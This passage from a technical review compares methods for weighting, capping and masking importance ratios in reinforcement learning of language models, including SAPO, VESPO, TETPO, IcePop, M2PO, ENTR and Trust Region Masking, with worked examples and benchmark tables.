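$$r\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2}(r-1)\right).$$

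The second factor, the gate, equals 1 when the ratio is 1 and falls as the ratio moves away from 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how fast it falls, and is 1.0 for good responses and 1.05 for bad ones. Gao and colleagues damp bad responses more strongly because lowering one token's probability raises the scores of many others, most of which are unsuitable.

The gate is weaker than PPO's clip for moderate drift. At a ratio of 2 the gate is 0.79, which gives the token a weight of 1.57, compared with 1 for a token whose probability hasn't changed. The gate doesn't fall to one half until the ratio reaches about 2.8. It also falls only slightly for tokens that have become less likely. Even at a ratio of 0, the lowest possible, it is 0.79 for good responses and 0.77 for bad ones. A token in a bad response that has lost half its probability keeps a weight of 0.47, while PPO would have removed its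 gradient.

Gao and colleagues also show that the average gate over a response is close to a smooth gate on GSPO's geometric mean when drift is small and similar across tokens. But this smooth gate is far weaker than GSPO's clipping. At GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004, where GSPO starts to drop good responses, the smooth gate would reduce the weight by less than a ten-millionth.

The main experiment started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO and GRPO with routing replay both collapsed early. SAPO stayed stable longer without replay and reached higher accuracy on three competition benchmarks. The paper gives these results only as curves, and according to its discussion, every method may eventually become unstable. SAPO also outperformed both baselines when used to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on text and image tasks, with two updates per batch.

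The temperature test is harder to interpret. Training was most stable with a temperature of 1.05 for bad responses and least stable with 0.95. But raising the temperature from 0.95 to 1.05 lowers a token's weight by only about 1% at a ratio of 0.5 and less than 5% at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 10, both weights are below 0.01. Either training is extremely sensitive to these small changes, or chance differences between runs explain part of the result. Gao and colleagues don't mention repeated runs.

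*ARLArena* (2026), which studied models that act over several turns, is less favourable to SAPO. It points out that SAPO treats each token separately and doesn't explicitly stop a few extreme tokens from destabilising a whole response. In its experiments, clipping whole responses was key to stable training.

### Damping whole responses

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, apply a smooth weight to the full product $W$ of a response's token ratios. They begin by asking which distribution of responses, $Q$, the reweighted data should represent. It should stay close to the sampling policy $\mu$ but lean towards responses that the current policy favours, without relying on very large ratios. In symbols, they minimise

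$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mu) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log W] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[W] \le C.$$

The solution is $Q \propto \mu\, W^{\alpha} e^{-\lambda W}$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier that enforces the limit. The responses already come from $\mu$, so the remaining factors are the weight. Rescaled to equal 1 at $W = 1$, it is

$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1-W)}.$$

VESPO uses $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$ for good responses, and $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 2$ for bad ones. These values keep every response's weight at or below 1.24, however old the response is. The derivation gives the shape of the curve but not these constants, which Shen and colleagues treat as settings to tune. With $\alpha = 1$ and no limit on $W$, $Q$ would be the current policy, so powers of 2 and 3 go further than an exact correction would.

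VESPO never sets a weight to exactly zero, but it can come very close. In the normal model with $\sigma = 0.05$, a typical response of 1,000 tokens has $W = 0.29$, which gives a weight of 0.70 if the response is good and 0.10 if it is bad. At 4,000 tokens, the typical weights are about 0.0009 and 0.000002. Most weights shrink as the policy drifts further, which may slow further drift even if Adam offsets part of the effect.

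Shen and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch from 4 to 64, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks was:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
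| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

VESPO performed best at all five levels of staleness, and its reward curve was nearly the same at each. The results with four updates per batch also support Gao and colleagues' finding that SAPO can beat GSPO. But SAPO's reward became unstable at eight or more updates per batch, and its accuracy collapsed at 32. Every run lasted 1,500 updates, so those with 64 updates per batch used only about 23 rounds of generation.

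The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, but that is unlikely to explain a lead of 5 to 13 points over the best baseline. But much of the advantage seems specific to the mixture-of-experts model. With eight updates per batch, VESPO and SAPO tied at 60.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base, and VESPO only slightly outscored GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 28.3% to 26.8%. After the larger model was trained on programming problems, VESPO averaged 63.0% on three code benchmarks and SAPO averaged 61.8%, with ten attempts allowed per problem.

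On the same mixture-of-experts model, also with eight updates per batch, they compared VESPO with three more methods:

| Method | How it limits the weight | Accuracy | Problem during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPO | Caps each token ratio | 48.7% | Collapsed around step 280 |
| TOPR | Limits a length-normalised ratio to 0–1 for bad responses | 48.7% | Learned slowly, with short responses |
| BAPO | Adjusts PPO's clipping limits during training | 63.6% | Entropy exploded after step 1,100 |
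| VESPO | Smooth weight on the full product | 70.0% | None reported |

Shen and colleagues blame CISPO's collapse on its lack of control over the variance of whole responses. They list the limits used for GRPO and GSPO and the temperatures used for SAPO, but not the cap used for CISPO, so a poorly suited cap could also be responsible.

VESPO also worked under engine mismatch. GRPO's training reward levelled off at about 0.60, and adding either TIS or routing replay raised it. VESPO alone matched GRPO with routing replay, and VESPO with routing replay had the highest reward.

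### Adjusting the weights to the batch

An ordinary importance ratio divides by the sampling policy's probability for a response, so it can become enormous when that probability is tiny. GEPO (group expectation policy optimization) instead divides the current policy's probability for each response by an estimate of the average probability over the group, according to *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026). One tiny sampling probability can then no longer inflate a weight, and every response still contributes.

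Dividing by the average probability of the responses makes their weights unequal even without drift. Suppose two responses have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 under both policies. Their exact ratios are 1, but dividing by the average of 0.02 gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues object that GEPO's formula has no parameter for adjusting its strength, so if a few responses hold most of a group's weight, nothing spreads it more evenly. In their experiments, GEPO's accuracy fell sharply near steps 200 and 450, which they blame on batches with a low effective sample size. That is plausible, but they don't report the effective sample size at those steps.

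Their own method, TETPO, raises the full product of each response's token ratios, $\rho_i$, to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and divides by the group average:

$$w_i = \frac{\rho_i^{\alpha}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \rho_j^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the responses keep their original relative weights, and at $\alpha = 0$ all weights are equal. For each prompt, TETPO picks the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the effective sample size at or above a target, which was 85% of the group size in the experiments. Lowering $\alpha$ never reduces the effective sample size, so the trainer can find it by binary search, which added no measurable time.

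Suppose a group has four responses with ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 10. They count as only 1.7 equally weighted responses, and the target is 3.4. TETPO reaches this target with $\alpha \approx 0.35$, which changes the weights to 0.59, 0.76, 0.96 and 1.69. In a group with milder ratios, $\alpha$ would stay at 1.

For a fixed $\alpha$, these are the exact importance weights, up to sampling error in the group average, for a policy between the current and sampling policies, proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\alpha}\mu^{1-\alpha}$. GSPO's geometric mean raises the sequence ratio to the power $\alpha = 1/T$, where $T$ is the response length, so long responses get almost no correction. VESPO instead uses powers of 2 and 3, which exaggerate the differences between small ratios.

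Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues emphasise that tempering never gives a response zero weight. But TETPO then clips the tempered weights as PPO does, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and they acknowledge that this can still remove gradients. In the example, the last response would lose its gradient if it were good, and the first two would lose theirs if they were bad, even though the second has a ratio of exactly 1. If the tempered weights are log-normal and meet the 85% target, clipping removes about a quarter of the good responses and over a third of the bad ones.

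The tests used responses between 1 and 32 updates old, with the age chosen at random for each response. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three random seeds, was:

| Method | Qwen3-Base-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | 39.0% | 16.1% |
| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| TETPO | 44.4% | 18.5% |

The standard deviations between seeds were 0.3 to 0.9 points, so TETPO's leads of 2.1 and 2.3 points are probably real in this setup. Both models are small, and the ratios were only approximate because the engine sampled from a restricted set of likely tokens while the trainer used probabilities from before the restriction. The guarantee on effective sample size still holds for these ratios, but they can't be interpreted as exact weights for an intermediate policy.

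### Smoothness or strength?

The methods give very different weights to the same ratio. For TIS and CISPO the table uses a cap of 2, and for TETPO it uses the group above, before clipping:

| Method and ratio | Response | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, token | Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO clipping, token | Bad | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| TIS, engine factor | Either | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
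| CISPO, token | Either | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SAPO, token | Good | 0.47 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.005 |
| SAPO, token | Bad | 0.47 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.003 |
| VESPO, whole response | Good | 1.12 | 1 | 0.20 | below 0.000001 |
| VESPO, whole response | Bad | 0.34 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.00002 |
| TETPO, whole response | Either | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.69 |

GEPO has no row in the table because its weights depend on the responses' probabilities as well as their ratios. The columns also aren't directly comparable between tokens and responses. A ratio of 10 is extreme for a token, but a response of 1,000 tokens reaches a ratio of 10 if each token becomes 0.23% more likely.

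The experiments don't separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of a looser limit. SAPO's gate halves a token's weight at a ratio of about 2.8, while the GRPO baseline stops training on tokens from good responses at 1.27. A fairer comparison would be GRPO with a hard limit near 2.8, applied to bad responses as well. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues list a method that truncates weights to reach a target effective sample size, but report no results for it. They also didn't test targets other than 85%.

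VESPO's ablations come closer, but none replaced the smooth curve with a matched hard limit. One version divided $\log W$ by the length of the response before applying the curve and collapsed around step 350. Shen and colleagues conclude that length normalisation biases training towards longer responses. But normalisation also brings nearly every ratio close to 1, where the curve hardly damps anything, so that version may have failed because it damped too little. Shen and colleagues attribute VESPO's advantage to the combination of whole-response ratios, a smooth curve and the derivation.

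Smoothness alone doesn't prevent collapse. With 64 updates per batch, SAPO's accuracy fell to 16.5%, while GRPO's hard clipping kept it at 48.6%. How a method treats bad responses that have already become less likely may matter more. When Shen and colleagues used VESPO's good-response settings for bad responses too, a bad response that had lost half its probability had a weight of 1.12 instead of 0.34, and training became unstable. They found that moderate changes to the settings did little harm as long as these responses had low enough weights. Tian and colleagues' masking experiments also suggest this, although they removed tokens outright.

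## When does it help to drop tokens or whole responses?

Capping and damping shrink extreme weights, whereas masking removes them by setting the gradient of a token or a whole response to zero. PPO's clip already does this to tokens whose ratio has passed a fixed limit. Newer rules use different criteria for what to drop, and they have worked best when they removed very few tokens or targeted engine mismatch without interfering with ordinary learning. Dropping whole responses has stabilised some runs, but it removes long responses far more often than short ones.

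### Tokens on which the engines disagree

IcePop comes from *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team's report on training Ring-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. The trainer computes each token's engine factor, $k = \pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$, and multiplies the token's PPO term by

$$\mathcal{M}(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

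PPO's clip still handles staleness separately. Compared with truncated importance sampling (TIS) at a cap of 2, IcePop is stricter at both extremes but more permissive in between:

| Engine factor | Weight with TIS | Weight with IcePop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |

The Ling Team compared IcePop with TIS and GRPO on Ring-mini-2.0, which has 16.8 billion parameters. The starting model scored 63% on AIME 2025. IcePop improved on that by more than 14% (it is unclear whether this is relative or in percentage points) and finished 6% ahead of TIS in relative terms. The comparison doesn't show which part of IcePop's rule helped, because IcePop drops tokens whose importance ratios are too high or too low and also gives some tokens a larger weight than TIS does.

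The lower limit is harder to justify than the upper one. Yu and colleagues measured engine disagreement in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. With uncapped engine factors, their bound on the gradient's squared error was more than twenty times the corresponding figure with no weights. Large factors cause this increase, since a factor below 1 can only shrink a gradient. Dropping tokens with small factors therefore adds bias but removes little variance.

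A fixed range also acts almost entirely on uncertain tokens. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ the gap between the two engines in log-odds, Yu and colleagues show that

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose $e^{\varepsilon} = 6$. A token with $p = 0.1$ has a factor of 5.5, and IcePop drops it. A token with $p = 0.9$ has a factor of 1.5, and IcePop keeps it, although the engines disagree by the same amount in log-odds. In the paper's measurements, the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the model's confidence, so the same gap is about equally abnormal for both tokens. The paper proposes a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a setting, which tightens as the token becomes more certain. This method had the highest average of those tested on all three mixture-of-experts models.

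KPop, another 2026 method, replaces the ratio with a KL divergence between two outcomes: the sampled token and everything else. With trainer probability $p$ and engine probability $q$, one direction of this divergence is

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

KPop drops the token if the divergence is above a threshold. The two tokens that Qi and colleagues used to criticise the ratio show the difference:

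| Engine's probability | Trainer's probability | Engine factor | IcePop | Two-outcome KL, in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Drops | 0.009 and 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Keeps | 0.18 and 0.43 |

KPop would drop the second token before the first, because far more probability has moved. But reducing the distribution to two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, is still crude. The divergence is zero if the engines give the sampled token the same probability, even if they disagree completely about the alternatives.

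DPPO, Qi and colleagues' method, uses more of the distribution. Inference engines usually report only the $K$ largest log-probabilities at each position, so a practical version of DPPO computes the divergence over those tokens. DPPO keeps PPO's rule about direction, dropping a token only if its ratio has risen when its advantage is positive or fallen when its advantage is negative. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions that rule because it depends only on the sampled token, whose ratio may not show whether an update would raise or lower the divergence. It proposes basing the direction test on the divergence instead.

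### Stale data and the cost of clipping

Stale data pose a different problem because much of the drift reflects what the model has learned since the responses were sampled. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, tested how much useful information such data still hold. They stored each batch of rollouts until the trainer had made 256 further updates, then used it once, spread over four updates. The data were therefore 256 to 259 updates old, except at the start, when the trainer used responses from the original model.

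Training on stale responses with ordinary GRPO clipping was stable but reached lower accuracy than training on fresh data. Without clipping, accuracy first rose well above the clipped run, sometimes matching training on fresh data, and then collapsed. The two stale runs differed only in clipping, so clipping must have caused much of the early accuracy gap relative to fresh data, and the stale responses still contained plenty of useful training signal.

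Clipping removed a small but non-random share of tokens. On Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens with stale data and 0.05% with fresh data. In 90 million tokens from a run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's average entropy was higher at tokens whose ratios were further from 1. The words that GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus", "simplify" and "verify", which often begin or connect steps of an argument. MiniMax had also noticed clipping remove such words, with much fresher data.

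M2PO, their alternative, sets a budget for the whole batch instead of a limit for each token. It works as follows:

1. Select the tokens that PPO could clip: those from good responses with a ratio above 1 and those from bad responses with a ratio below 1.
2. Compute the mean of $(\log r)^2$ over the selected tokens.
3. If the mean is above 0.04, drop the token with the largest value and recompute, until the mean meets the budget.

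Squaring the log ratios keeps increases and decreases in probability from cancelling out. Without squaring, the logs of a ratio of 3 and a ratio of 1/3 would add up to zero.

Suppose a batch has ten selected tokens from good responses. Eight have a log ratio of 0.1 (a ratio of about 1.1), one has 0.5 (about 1.6) and one has 1.1 (about 3). The mean squared log ratio is 0.154. Dropping the token with the largest ratio lowers the mean to 0.037, and the procedure stops. PPO would also have removed the token with a ratio of 1.6.

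The budget doesn't limit any single token's ratio. Among 1,000 selected tokens with log ratios of 0.1, one more token could have a ratio of 240 and still be kept at full weight. Zheng and colleagues prove that the budget bounds the variance of the ratios, but the proof assumes a maximum ratio that the algorithm doesn't enforce. M2PO also never drops tokens whose ratios have risen in bad responses, and PPO doesn't limit the weight of these tokens either.

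It worked well nonetheless. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, stale | GSPO, stale | M2PO, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
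| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | not reported | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | not reported | 52.6% |

M2PO dropped 0.06% of tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model, about a twentieth of what GRPO clipped on equally old data. The same budget worked for every model. Accuracy was similar over a wide range of budgets, but very small budgets reduced it and very large ones led to collapse. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, most of the other methods tested, including CISPO, broke down early.

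The table has no M2PO run on fresh data, so the scores don't show that stale data are as good as fresh data. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its performance on the same eight benchmarks. But Lei and colleagues' tests provide some independent support. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on stale data, M2PO also did far better than GRPO and GSPO.

It is less clear why such a small mask prevents collapse. Tian and colleagues found that dropping bad tokens whose ratios had become tiny was not enough, because the text after them caused the damage. M2PO also keeps that text. It may work because it removes tokens earlier, before training has pushed their probabilities so low, but the experiments don't test this.

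### Limits that depend on entropy or staleness

Two methods from 2026 adjust the limit for each token. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, scale it by the entropy $H_t$ of the sampling policy at that position. Their method, ENTR, drops a token if

$$\frac{(\log r_t)^2}{H_t + \epsilon} > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strictness and $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator above zero. With $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, chosen here for illustration, the permitted range for the ratio is 0.87 to 1.15 at an entropy of 0.01, and 0.37 to 2.7 at an entropy of 1.

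ENTR sets a tighter limit on the ratio where the model is almost certain of the next token. The same change in the logits moves the ratio more where the model is uncertain, so a large ratio there may be ordinary learning. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given maximum change in the logits, the mean square of the log ratio is at most proportional to the entropy. Where the model is almost certain, the sampler occasionally picks an unlikely token, and a tiny difference between the training and inference engines then produces a large ratio.

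In responses written by several versions of the model, entropy and the log ratio jumped together where new weights took over partway through. A fixed limit would drop many of the tokens at these jumps, while ENTR keeps most of them. The paper describes these deviations as exploration, but that is an interpretation it did not test by measurement.

They compared methods on searching for answers with Qwen3-8B (seven test sets) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (BrowseComp-Plus), and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B:

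| Method | Search, seven sets | BrowseComp-Plus | School mathematics with tools | AIME 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, synchronous | 36.2% | 38.6% | 96.1% | 17.5% |
| GRPO, asynchronous | 30.9% | 28.9% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| IcePop | 32.3% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 15.8% |
| KPop | 33.0% | 34.9% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 34.1% | 33.7% | 95.3% | 16.3% |
| ENTR | 35.7% | 37.3% | 95.7% | 17.0% |

ENTR came close to synchronous training on all four tasks and was 2.6 times as fast per step on the AIME training run. But Zhao and colleagues applied every rule to the total ratio, which includes staleness, whereas the original IcePop and KPop act only on the engine factor. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well those two methods handle engine mismatch. ENTR's lead over M2PO on AIME is also small, given that the test used 90 problems with four answers each.

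An ablation on BrowseComp-Plus supports both parts of the rule. A fixed limit gave a score of 32.5%. Keeping the uncertain tokens it would have dropped raised the score to 35.1%, and dropping the near-certain tokens it would have kept gave 34.7% alone. Doing both gave 37.3%.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to separate which tokens a rule drops from how many. On school mathematics with tools, they set every rule to drop 0.07% of tokens at the start and left the limits fixed:

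| Method | Tokens dropped later | Mean entropy of dropped tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcePop | 19.16% | 3.47 | 65.3% |
| KPop | 17.35% | 2.93 | 70.5% |
| M2PO | 0.24% | 1.89 | 94.4% |
| ENTR | 0.12% | 0.11 | 95.7% |

The results suggest that the number of tokens dropped matters more than which ones, although the paper concludes the opposite. M2PO and ENTR dropped very different tokens and finished 1.3 points apart, while the two methods that ended up dropping nearly a fifth of the data did far worse. Those large shares may partly be a result of failure rather than its cause, since importance ratios spread out when a run is failing.

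Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, tighten the limit where the ratio is unusually large for the batch. Their method, SAT, finds the 90th percentile $q$ of $|\log r|$ and leaves PPO's range unchanged for tokens below it. For the others, it multiplies the distance between 1 and the limit by

$$\frac{1}{1 + (|\log r|/q)^2},$$

but only on the side where the ratio already lies. Updates that would bring the policy back are unaffected.

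Suppose $q = 0.05$ and PPO's upper limit is 1.2. A token with a ratio of 1.105 has a log ratio of 0.1, which is twice $q$, so SAT lowers its limit to 1.04, and the token loses its gradient if it comes from a good response. The effective upper limit in this batch is about 1.07. If drift is so widespread that $q$ is above 0.22, every token SAT would affect is already outside PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2, so SAT changes nothing. At these limits, SAT can therefore help only while most tokens are still close to the sampling policy.

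SAT and ENTR also differ on tokens where the model is uncertain, which is where most large ratios occur. SAT tightens the limit there, while ENTR relaxes it. Yang and colleagues tested SAT with GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, updating the engines' weights every step or every eight steps. With routing replay, the best scores on AIME 2024 were 35.8% and 34.8%, a difference well within sampling error because each score is based on only 240 answers. In their motivating experiment, another method with an interval of eight steps peaked near 34% on the evaluation benchmark and then fell to 14%. SAT may therefore help by preventing such a fall rather than by raising the peak.

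### Treating some tokens as on-policy

Selective importance sampling (SIS), from *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, keeps every token but drops the importance weights of some. It uses rejection sampling, a way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. At each position, the trainer finds $M$, the largest ratio of any possible token. It accepts the sampled token, whose ratio is $r$, with probability $r/M$. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio $r$. To save time, the trainer searches for $M$ only among the sampling policy's most likely tokens. This search adds about 1% to the time of each training step.

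Accepted tokens do follow the current policy's distribution, as the paper proves. It then concludes that setting their weights to 1 introduces no bias, which is wrong if the rejected tokens stay in the batch. In the earlier two-action example, A has a ratio of 0.78 and B has 3, so $M = 3$:

| Action | Share of old samples | Chance of acceptance | Average weight with SIS | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
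| A | 90% | 26% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| B | 10% | 100% | 1 | 3 |

B makes up 30% of the accepted samples, which matches its probability under the current policy. But with the rejected samples included, B's average weight is 1 and the estimated reward is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same as with no correction. Rejected samples no longer follow the sampling policy's distribution, so their old ratios are the wrong weights. Discarding them would make the estimate correct but would lose two-thirds of the data in this example.

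In general, the average weight is $r + r(1-r)/M$, which equals $r$ only when $r = 1$. The token with the largest ratio always loses its correction.

The paper's second argument is that SIS lowers the bound on the error of token ratios, because accepted tokens no longer add to the total of $|\log r_t|$. By the same reasoning, setting every weight to 1 would reduce the error to zero however far the policy had drifted.

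SIS may still help training. The paper reports consistent gains from adding it to several algorithms, on mathematics and search tasks with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. A likely reason is that PPO doesn't clip accepted tokens, since their ratios now count as 1. Tokens with large ratios are the most likely to be accepted, so SIS keeps many tokens from good responses that clipping would remove. Giving them a weight of 1 also reduces variance.

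### Dropping the whole response

Trust Region Masking, by Li and colleagues, discards an entire response if the KL divergence at any token is above a threshold. The engine stores its full next-token distribution at every position, and the trainer computes the divergence from that distribution to the current policy's. A second version discards the response if its average divergence is above a much lower threshold. In both, the trainer divides the gradient by the original number of responses, so the remaining ones don't gain weight.

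Storing full distributions takes a lot of memory, so the paper suggests estimates from the sampled token's ratio. It recommends $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ for the maximum, which gives the same value for ratios of 0.01 and 100. It recommends $r - 1 - \log r$ for the average, because its expected value is the KL divergence. With the first estimate and a limit of 0.05, a single token with a ratio outside 0.73 to 1.37 would be enough for the whole response to be discarded.

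The case for dropping whole responses starts from error bounds that depend on the largest divergence between the two policies after any text the model could reach. Li and colleagues argue that masking a token can't restore the guarantee because it leaves this maximum unchanged. But removing a response from the batch doesn't change either policy, so it leaves the maximum unchanged too. Their theorem requires the divergence to stay within the limit for all reachable text, including text that isn't in the batch. They suggest that an acceptance rate above 70% gives reasonable confidence that this condition holds, but a single rejected response already proves that it fails. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they make a weaker claim, that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

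A better argument for dropping the whole response is that masking only the bad token leaves the text after it in the update. Tian and colleagues' experiments support removing that text, but dropping everything after the token worked as well as dropping the whole response. The text before the token may be good training data.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, using vLLM for generation and FSDP for training. PPO's clip, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28, led to a larger engine mismatch than plain token ratios did, and the run collapsed. Masking responses with a threshold of 0.05 on the maximum, or 0.001 on the average, kept training stable.

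Stability seems sensitive to the thresholds. When they were doubled, to 0.1 and 0.002, training collapsed with either limit alone but was stable with both. The paper infers that one limit catches extreme tokens and the other catches accumulated drift. But using both also drops more responses than using either alone, which could itself explain the stability. A threshold may also not transfer between models. Ma and colleagues measured an engine mismatch below 0.001 per token for their model without experts and above it for their mixture-of-experts model. An average limit of 0.001 would therefore accept typical responses from the first model and reject typical responses from the second, even before training.

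### Why long responses suffer most

A rule that rejects a response for any single token becomes stricter as responses get longer. If each token breaks the limit with probability $v$, independently of the others, a response of $T$ tokens survives with probability $(1-v)^T \approx e^{-vT}$. At a rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Length in tokens | Responses lost |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 33% |
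| 16,000 | 80% |
| 65,536 | 99.9% |

Token masking at the same rate would remove 0.01% of tokens at every length. Response masking also changes the mix of training data. If half the responses in a batch have 1,000 tokens and the other half have 16,000, only 18% of the surviving responses are long. The model then learns less from the problems that need the most reasoning.

Clustering makes the losses smaller. If violations come in groups of four, a response has only a quarter as many separate places to fail, and the loss at 4,000 tokens falls from 33% to about 10%. Li, Zhang and colleagues found weaker clustering than this in low-precision training.

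With a limit on the average divergence, long responses almost always pass if their typical divergence is below the limit and almost always fail if it is above, because averages vary less in long responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule limiting the maximum divergence has a length bias, and they propose a version that adjusts scores for position and length.

### Rejecting on the engine factor

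A response can have a large total ratio because the training and inference engines disagree or because the model has learned since sampling it. Rejecting the response makes more sense in the first case. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared two rejection rules while training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using the zero-mismatch VeXact engine as the standard. One run rejected a response when the part of its ratio due to engine disagreement, accumulated over the response, was too far from 1. Another used the total ratio, which also includes how much the policy has changed since sampling.

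Rejecting responses based on the engine factor gave a higher reward than rejecting them based on the total ratio. The proposed explanation is that the engine factor measures how close the trainer's starting policy is to the policy that generated the text, while PPO's clip already limits how far training moves the policy from that starting point. A test on the total ratio partly duplicates the clip and can discard responses simply because training has changed their probabilities.

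Adding TIS to rejection on the engine factor brought the reward closest to the VeXact run. The combination makes sense because one badly mismatched token can distort the update even if the response as a whole looks acceptable. But some of the gain may come from how TIS changes PPO's clipping. With TIS, the clip applies only to the staleness factor, whereas in the runs that only rejected responses, it applied to the total ratio, where engine noise can trigger it.

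The test also compared scoring a response by the sum of $-\log k$ over its tokens with scoring it by the sum of $k - 1 - \log k$, and found little difference. The second sum grows steadily with length, so a fixed threshold on it is more likely to reject long responses. The thresholds came from earlier papers, and the study describes such settings as largely ad hoc without a zero-mismatch run to calibrate them. The study didn't match the number of responses that the two signals rejected, so the ranking could depend on the thresholds.

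### Masking in a very large run

Ring-1T is the largest-scale example of token masking. The Ling Team used IcePop, which masks tokens, for the reasoning stage of training, with 480 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and up to 65,536 tokens per response. In their GRPO run without IcePop, the gradients and the gap between the training and inference engines both grew rapidly. With IcePop, the gap stayed much smaller and training remained stable.

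*Every Step Evolves* also includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a constant factor at every step. Such growth fits the failing run better than the roughly constant mismatch that Li, Zhou and Lan measured in short experiments. The Ling Team acknowledges that IcePop doesn't remove the numerical differences, which remain a possible source of instability. The team lists plain GRPO for the later stage on general tasks, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens.

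Masking whole responses would be much harder at this scale. If a single violating token were enough to reject a response, keeping at least 95% of responses at Ring-1T's maximum length would require a violation rate below about 1 in 1.3 million tokens.

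## Do smoothing and filtering bias the update?

Smoothing and filtering both bias the update. The importance ratio gives the right answer on average only if the trainer uses it unchanged and keeps every sample. Smoothing, capping and masking break that condition, but they lower the variance. Whether the lower variance is worth the bias depends on the number of samples and on how far the two policies have drifted apart.

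### Bias and variance in the two-action example

In the earlier example, the sampling policy picks the rewarded action B with probability 0.1 and the current policy picks it with probability 0.3. The ratios are 3 for B and 0.78 for A, and the true expected reward is 0.3. With $n$ samples, the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of one sample divided by $n$:

| Weighting | Average estimate | Variance of one sample | Error, 1 sample | Error, 10 samples | Error, 100 samples |
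|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Weight of 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| Ratios above 2 masked | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With one sample, masking has the lowest error, even though its estimate is always 0. With ten samples the cap is best, and with more than 45 the exact ratio is best, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias. A training batch contains millions of tokens, but few responses share the same text beyond their opening. The trainer may therefore have hundreds of samples of a common choice but only a single sample of a rare choice.

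Li's documentation for the verl framework describes an option to divide the capped weights by their batch average, so that they average 1 again. In this example, the capped weights average 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.22. This restores the overall scale, but B still has too little weight relative to A.

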